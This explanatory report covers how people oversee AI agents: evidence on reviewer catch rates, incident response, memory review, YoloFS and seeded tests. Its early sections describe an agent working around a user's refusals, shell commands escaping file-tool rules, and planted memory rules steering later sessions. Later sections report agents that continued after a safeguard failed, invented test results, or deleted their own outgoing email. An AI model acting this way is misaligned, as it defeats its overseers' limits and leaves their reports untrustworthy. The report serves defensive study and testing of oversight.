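*Let the Agent Do It?* draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and a later survey of 115. One interviewee, debugging with Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission, refused several requests. After a while the agent stopped asking but carried on working. The interviewee felt that it had "worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do", and couldn't tell whether the new approach still respected the limit. This is one person's recollection, and no attacker was involved. The agent may have found a legitimate alternative, but a reviewer who can't tell that from a workaround doesn't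 know what the refusal achieved.

The paper recommends that tools let people rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. An agent told "don't read my passwords file" could still get the password another way, which "do nothing that requires my password" would also rule out. In the invoice errand, the broader refusal would be "send the auditor no individual rows in any form". A broad refusal, like any standing rule, is much more reliable if software enforces it.

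There is firmer evidence that agents can get around narrow rules. In 77 of the 290 public reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyzed, shell commands escaped the rules on the agent's built-in file tools, so an agent blocked from reading a file with one of those tools could still read it through the shell. Agents also sometimes continue when a safeguard fails. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) made a protective step such as a file scan fail, and agents went ahead without the protection in 41 of 249 runs. None of these runs involved planted text or a human refusal.

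Planted text can also affect later sessions, because many agents save a user's preferences and reload them. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an imported note that tells an agent to name a different company as the recipient in future expense summaries. The agent saves this as a rule and still names the wrong company in a new session, even after someone deletes the imported note.

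They built 288 such cases and ran them on four combinations of agent and model. Once an instruction from outside content had entered memory, it changed the later decision in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the combination. In an average of 56% of cases, the agent made the attacker's choice, completed the user's task and showed no sign of trouble. These rates don't measure how often planted text gets into memory, because they cover only cases in which it did. The first task also explicitly asked the agent to adopt a convention, which made saving the instruction more likely.

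### The response, step by step

Most refusals don't need the full procedure. A reviewer who just prefers another method can say so and let the agent continue. The full procedure is for when a harmful action has already run, or when an agent that has read untrusted input proposes something the user's request doesn't explain. Repeated refusals are another reason to step in, and they also make auto mode return to ordinary prompts.

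The reasons for these steps come mostly from how agents work, not from trials of the whole sequence.

1. **Stop the run.** An agent that keeps working can try another route or remove evidence while the reviewer is still thinking. Any scheduled jobs and other agents that share its files should stop too. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also advises blocking the malicious document, address or email so that the system can't retrieve it again.

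2. **Keep the log.** Before cleaning anything up, copy the conversation, the tool calls and results, the approvals and the memory files to a place the agent can't write to. The later steps depend on knowing what the agent read and what it did afterwards. According to the consultancy RockCyber, the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, advises recording prompts, model activity, tool executions and changes to memory. The operator has to switch this recording on before an incident.

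3. **Restart without the suspect content.** Telling the agent to ignore the vendor's note leaves the note in front of the model. A new session should begin with the user's original request and leave out both the note and anything the agent wrote after reading it, including a summary of the old session. Saved memory should stay off until someone has checked it. *PropGuard* (2026), a research system for teams of agents, takes a similar approach. It discards corrupted tool output and has the agent answer the original task again, calling the tool afresh if necessary.

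4. **Inspect saved memory.** Otherwise the next session may load the instruction again. The reviewer should check every entry written since the agent read the suspect text, along with project files of standing instructions. Searching for the attacker's exact words isn't enough, because agents reword their notes. *Bad Memory* (2026) includes an unrelated task in its tests for this reason, since ordinary work may lead an agent to consolidate or rewrite what it has saved.

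5. **Revoke exposed credentials.** A clean agent doesn't help if someone else has a copy of its password. The operator should replace every key or token that the agent could have disclosed. If the log suggests that one has already leaked, this step should come immediately after stopping the run. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) puts it among the first actions in a severe compromise, because it removes the agent's authority even while the cause is unknown.

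6. **Undo the changes.** The operator should restore files from a copy that predates the suspect text, since a later backup may contain the damage. The same paper recommends keeping backups out of ordinary agents' reach, in case an attack targets the backups as well.

7. **Check the outcome in the affected system.** The agent's closing message can conceal an attack, and so can the mailbox, as when the email agent in HAT-Lab deleted its own reply. The mail server's log or the bank's record is better evidence if the agent can't alter it.

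Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, automate part of this work with a system that detects an incident, guides the agent through containment and recovery, and writes a rule to block similar incidents. They report success rates above 90% for detection, remediation and prevention of repeats. But the agent uses its own tools to carry out the containment and recovery. If planted text may still be influencing the agent, a person or separate software should carry out those steps instead.

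### Reviewing saved memory

Checking an agent's memory is a different task from answering approval prompts, and one small test suggests that people can do it well. In *VerificAgent*, Nguyen, Desai and colleagues (2025) built a system for agents that operate Microsoft Office through the screen. The agent writes down lessons from practice tasks, people correct the list, and the software freezes it before deployment.

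To test the defenses, the researchers tried 60 times to put a harmful rule into memory. One automated filter reduced each session to a summary of what mattered for the task, and another discarded phrases that would change the agent's behavior. Thirteen rules got through both filters, and human reviewers removed them all.

The reviewers had advantages over someone at an approval prompt. They weren't waiting for a task to finish, and finding bad entries was their main job. They could also judge many of the rules without tracing earlier steps. For example, one of the 13 was the obviously objectionable "Never ask permission before deleting old file versions".

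A more careful attacker would plant a less obvious memory entry. The expense rule in *MemHarmBench*, for example, looks like an ordinary business preference, and a reviewer could recognize it as planted only by knowing where it came from. Each memory entry should therefore record its source, including the session and document that led the agent to write it.

Thirteen cases are also weak evidence, since a reviewer who caught only 80% of such entries would still catch all 13 about one time in 18. The attack text came from a chat instruction, not from content the agent read while working, so the test did not cover indirect prompt injection. The removal of all 13 does not show how many sound entries the same reviewers would delete by mistake.

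The work is manageable if the list is short. In a separate test, experienced reviewers needed about 7 minutes to check 50 entries with an AI tool that highlighted doubtful phrases, and an hour with a spreadsheet. At the faster rate, 1,000 entries would take two hours and twenty minutes. Nguyen and colleagues warn that an agent in constant use may produce thousands of memory events a day. After an incident, reviewers can use the log to narrow the list to entries written since the agent read the suspect text.

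### What 290 reports of file damage reveal

Undoing an agent's changes is often harder than it sounds. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents damaging or leaking files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated harm. Only 21 involved prompt injection. The model's own wrong actions were its most common failure and contributed to 130 reports.

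User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports, including the 80 with automatic approval. In 31 of the 105, some of which also involved automatic approval, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

These counts can't show how often review fails, because nobody files a report when a user refuses a harmful command. But the counts do show that many of the failures attributed to review involved no decision about a particular action, so more careful reading would not have prevented them.

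Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% described permanent loss of some or all of the data, and another 29% described a recovery that took substantial effort. In the reports that recorded an agent's reaction, 68% of agents continued as if nothing had gone wrong, and 11% made false claims, such as presenting invented test results. The percentages probably overstate how serious a typical accident is, since people are more likely to report a lost drive than a file they restored in a minute.

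### A file system that holds changes back

The researchers responded by designing YoloFS, a file system that sits between the agent and the disk. When the agent edits, deletes or renames a file, YoloFS stores the change separately and leaves the original alone. The agent sees the new version and can keep working, but it can't apply the changes to the original files itself. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed, and decides whether to apply the changes.

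By default, YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot if a command did something unexpected. YoloFS keeps a record of the abandoned changes, so they remain available as evidence.

Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS controls access to sensitive files in advance. Suppose an agent builds a program, and a malicious component in it tries to read the user's private login key. An ordinary prompt would show only the build command. YoloFS lets the command run but halts the attempt to open the key and asks the user about that file. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies access.

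The researchers tested Claude Code on eleven tasks in which a routine command secretly deleted or overwrote files. The harm came from the commands, not from planted text that misled the agent. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in one. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes, but nobody had applied them to the original files, which were still intact.

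Those three cases would be the hardest for a person too, because the changes seemed to fit the task. In one, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. The agent saw the deletion but took it for a normal part of deployment. No person reviewed the changes, so the test doesn't show whether a user would have rejected them. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easy to spot. If planted text has persuaded an agent to delete a file, the agent may see nothing to correct.

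On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, it asked the user an average of 0.4 questions per task, down from 0.9. YoloFS therefore lets the agent ask less often while the user can still refuse changes.

### Effects that nobody can reverse

YoloFS covers only files, so in the invoice errand the user could discard report.csv but couldn't retrieve the email. The table separates what an operator can restore from what they can't.

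| Effect of the agent's action | What the operator can restore | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Changed or deleted file | The earlier version, if a snapshot or backup exists | Work that nobody had saved |
| Harmful rule in memory | The memory without that rule | Decisions the agent has already made under it |
| Exposed password or key | Control of the account, with a new credential | Anything an intruder has already copied or changed |
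| Payment | Sometimes the money, if the bank or recipient cooperates | The loss, if they don't |
| Email or upload | Nothing, once the recipient has the data | The recipient's copy |

A delay can make some of these actions reversible. If the mail system holds the agent's outgoing messages for ten minutes, the user can still cancel one after approving it by mistake. The delay helps only if something prompts her to look again, such as an alarm from a detector or a summary of the messages waiting to be sent.

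Once the auditor has the rows, the user can ask the auditor to delete them, and she can notify the suppliers whose data was in the file. She also needs to find out whether the agent sent the file to anyone else. She can check the mail server's log for emails, but a file shared through a link may have reached people whom no log identifies.

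## How to test whether the review works

Published catch rates for people who oversee agents range from under 10% to about 76%. The studies measured different things under different conditions, so an operator can't use any one figure to predict how well its own reviewers will do. The table compares five of the studies.

| | Li and colleagues (HAT-Lab) | Anthropic | *Looks Fine to Me* | Yan | Hossain and colleagues |
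|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 8.6–25% | 13.6% | 39% of silent defects | 40–60% | 45–76% |
| Cause of the harm | Planted text in eight of nine tasks | Text swapped into a prompt | Faults that researchers put in the code | Scripted overreach | Imitation of an agent misled by planted text |
| Harmful share | Every task | One prompt per session | Four of six tasks, two of them silent | 7 of 18 actions | 6 of 12 proposals |
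| What people expected | Only what the study's warnings told them | An evaluation, but not of what | Incomplete automatic checks | To supervise an assistant | To judge proposals |
| Length | About 40 minutes | Varied; over 50 prompts for some | Six programming tasks | About 11 minutes | About 20 minutes |
| What people saw | The agent's output and a warning | The command | The code, the requirements and the check results | A plain description of the action | From a short description to the full ledger |
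| Whose work | Invented office tasks | A test project | Set exercises | An invented day | Scripted scenarios |
| What counted as a catch | Answering "yes" or "unsure" afterwards | Refusing | Fixing the fault | Refusing, or a "never" rule | Refusing |

A test with a high share of harmful actions can overstate how well reviewers catch them, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people searching for rare targets also raise fewer false alarms, a sign that they have become less ready to report a target. The effect depends on the share of harmful actions that people have come to expect. HAT-Lab included an attack in every task and still recorded the lowest catch rate, presumably because its participants didn't know this.

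A study also overstates how well the review works if judging actions is the participant's whole job, the session is short, or every statement on the screen is true. Counting "unsure" as a catch, as HAT-Lab did, inflates the result further.

Other features make a study harder on the reviewer. Some of HAT-Lab's attacks left almost nothing for a person to find. In all five studies, the work wasn't the participants' own, and one programmer in *Looks Fine to Me* said he would have checked more if the tasks had felt important. People doing their own work may care more about it, but they are also in a hurry to finish, and none of these studies shows which effect is larger.

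Anthropic's 13.6% figure is the closest to everyday approval, because the dangerous command was rare and unannounced and the testers were busy with something else. But the command was probably easier to recognize than a disguised attack. The 76% figure is a better guide to what an attentive person can do with a good display and few cases. People in that study caught 45% with a plain prompt, so the display explains only part of the gap between 13.6% and 76%.

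### Feeling careful, acting carefully and catching the fault

*Looks Fine to Me*, published in October 2026, shows how misleading it can be for an operator to judge reviewers by their stated confidence or by logs of what they do, instead of testing them.

The study's 36 participants, most of them intermediate Python programmers, each did six short tasks with a coding agent. Smart glasses recorded where they looked, and a watch recorded their heart rate. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a *silent defect*, which passed the automatic checks that participants had to run before submitting their work. In the remaining two it had a *blatant defect*, which failed the checks and came with a comment exposing the problem.

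Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with recorded outcomes. They readily noticed the blatant defects, but this is weak evidence of vigilance because nobody could move on until the checks passed.

The paper separates three meanings of oversight. *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people thought they had checked, which they rated after each task. *Behavioral oversight* is what they visibly did to check, such as inspecting the code, running it or questioning the agent. *Effective oversight* means they found the defect and fixed it.

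Participants' confidence barely predicted whether they succeeded. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 silent defects they failed to fix. Visible checking predicted success only slightly better, as the table shows.

| How far participants got | Silent-defect tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the compulsory ones | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
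| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. An evaluator relying on an activity log would have credited them with extra checking in 92% of the tasks, more than twice the share in which they succeeded.

A sensible check can miss a fault. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal the fault, and neither did a test with a cancelled charge. A test with one charge and an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should have been zero. Similarly, a reviewer's check for damage to report.csv would not reveal the raw invoice rows.

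Some signals did differ between success and failure. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they resolved and 5.8 on those they missed, though fixing a defect also takes time. In successful tasks, they spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), which is consistent with stopping to read or think. People who felt they had been more thorough than usual were more often right. Neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably distinguished success from failure, so an operator gains little by monitoring them.

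Programming skill helped, whereas technical knowledge did not help in HAT-Lab. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no measurable difference.

The share of people who fixed a defect ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another, so a catch rate depends heavily on which defects the tester chooses. Alertness also seems to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the tasks differed, so the paper describes the decline as suggestive.

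### A seeded test, step by step

A seeded test measures effective oversight directly by recording whether a reviewer refuses a harmless imitation of a harmful action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that tests of oversight should measure detection, the quality of the intervention, the time and mental effort it takes, and recovery. An approval button is not evidence of any of these. No study described here has tried the whole procedure below, but parts of it draw on those studies' designs and mistakes.

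1. Choose the imitations. Some should be local violations, such as an email to a recipient the user has ruled out. Others should be cumulative, such as the invoice email with raw rows attached. For each one, prepare a legitimate twin, such as the same email with correct totals. Hossain and colleagues built their test of the monitor from matched pairs like these. Use several kinds of violation, because a team may catch nearly all of one kind and almost none of another.

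2. Make them safe and solvable. The software must discard the seeded action whatever the reviewer answers, and the files should contain invented data. Swapping the text of a prompt, as Anthropic did, is enough for a local violation. For a cumulative one, the log and the attachment have to match the story, because a careful reviewer will open them. Then ask a few colleagues who know that something is wrong to find it. If they can't, a miss reveals a fault in the display and says nothing about the reviewer's attention.

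3. Decide what to test. A seed placed directly in a prompt tests only the reviewer. A seed that enters as a proposed action also tests the signals and the automated reviewer, which may stop it before a person sees it or let it run without asking. The operator should record which part made the decision, so that it doesn't credit reviewers with the filter's catches.

4. Choose the timing at random, with some seeds early in sessions and some late. A seed held back until the fiftieth prompt may reach mainly the people who click fastest. Leave a long gap after each seed, since someone who has just met one may be unusually alert.

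5. Keep the seeds rare. One in 500 prompts may be a reasonable start. If one real action in 10,000 is harmful, that already makes apparent violations about 20 times as common as in untested work, so the measured rate may still be somewhat flattering.

6. Measure the refusals of legitimate actions over the same period. Someone other than the reviewer should judge a sample of ordinary refusals, as well as the answers to the legitimate twins. In Yan's study, people who had to allow or refuse every action blocked about 60% of overreach and let 94% of the required actions run. Without the second figure, the first could have come from people who refused most things. With both, the operator can calculate sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c).

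7. Debrief the reviewer. Reviewers should know in advance that tests occur, but not when. After a refusal, the operator should reveal the test before anyone revokes real credentials, unless it is also testing the response to an incident. After an approval, it can wait until the end of the session so that the news doesn't affect the next answers. The useful question is where the review failed. The reviewer may not have looked, may have checked the wrong thing, or may have seen the evidence and misread it. Each calls for a different repair.

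8. Clean up. The seed must not remain in the agent's memory, and an "always allow" click on a seeded prompt must not become a standing rule.

### How many tests are enough

A few tests give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 seeded harmful actions, the measured rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 68% to 99%.

To rule out a miss rate above 5% with 95% confidence, an operator needs at least 59 independent tests with no misses. A team that misses exactly 5% would catch all n tests with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. The table gives the number of tests for other target miss rates at the same confidence level.

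| Miss rate to rule out | Tests needed with no miss | Tests needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Above 20% | 14 | 22 |
| Above 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 1% | 299 | 473 |

Even a team that catches 99% of harmful actions has only about a 55% chance of getting through 60 tests without a miss. The operator should therefore decide beforehand how many tests to run and how many misses to accept. Adding tests until the result looks good could make an unreliable review appear reliable.

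Testing whether a new display helps takes even more data. Hossain and colleagues measured catch rates of 76% with the ledger and 67.5% with the log, using 120 harmful proposals for each. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, they would have needed about 450 harmful proposals per display, and more after accounting for the similarity between answers from the same person.

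The same problem affects seeded tests. Sixty copies of one simulated violation measure only how well reviewers catch that violation, and they will soon recognize it. With six kinds of violation and ten tests of each, catching all ten of one kind would still be compatible with a true catch rate of 69% for that kind.

At one seed in 500 prompts, ten reviewers who each answer 100 prompts a day would complete 60 tests in 30 working days. A single user would need 300 working days. A company that makes an agent can pool results from many people. Anthropic did this by giving each of its 1,053 testers one dangerous prompt. Pooling also keeps seeds rare for each person, but it gives only an average, so it can't identify an individual who approves everything.

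### What airports do with artificial threats

Airports have used seeded tests for years under the name *threat image projection*, and many countries require them. The software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, and the security officer gets feedback on their answer. At many airports, an officer who finds too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before returning to the job (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

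The inserted images could improve detection by making threats less rare and by supplying feedback that real threats almost never provide. Riz à Porta and colleagues consider an improvement plausible but did not measure one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes laboratory experiments with inserted targets, similar to the airport system. Its title claims a benefit, and its later experiments test whether that benefit extends to targets that look unlike the inserted ones and whether it depends on the feedback. Both questions matter for agents, because an operator can't seed every kind of attack. The evidence from medicine is less encouraging. In the breast-screening study mentioned earlier, inserted targets did no better than a second reader.

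Unrealistic images also distort the measurement. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional officers rate 600 images from an airport where officers found 88% of the inserted threats. After correcting for how they had chosen the sample, they found that 34% of the images looked wrong. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object or float at an odd angle. Others showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. These problems affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag.

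An officer who learns to spot bad editing will score well without getting better at finding guns, and might start searching for the editing. So the 88% is not a reliable estimate of how many real threats the officers would find. It also counts only hits, so an officer could raise it by stopping more bags, including harmless ones.

Seeded agent actions can also look artificial. The prompt may appear after an unusual delay, or the command may have nothing to do with the task, as was probably true of the command in Anthropic's study. An operator could check for this by mixing seeded actions with genuine ones and asking experienced reviewers to pick out the tests. If they can, the catch rate is too inflated to use. Reviewers also need instructions to treat every suspicious action as real, because otherwise they may mistake a real attack for another test.

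### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 legally requires human oversight for high-risk AI systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its purpose. Software that ranks job applicants, as one of the HAT-Lab agents did, is high-risk, while an agent that only reconciles invoices ordinarily isn't.

Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

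In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

Article 14 doesn't set a catch rate or prescribe a seeded test. Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can at each decision. The survey by Wu and colleagues also suggested that awareness alone is a weak safeguard. An operator that wants to show its oversight is effective will have to set a target catch rate and test whether its reviewers meet it.
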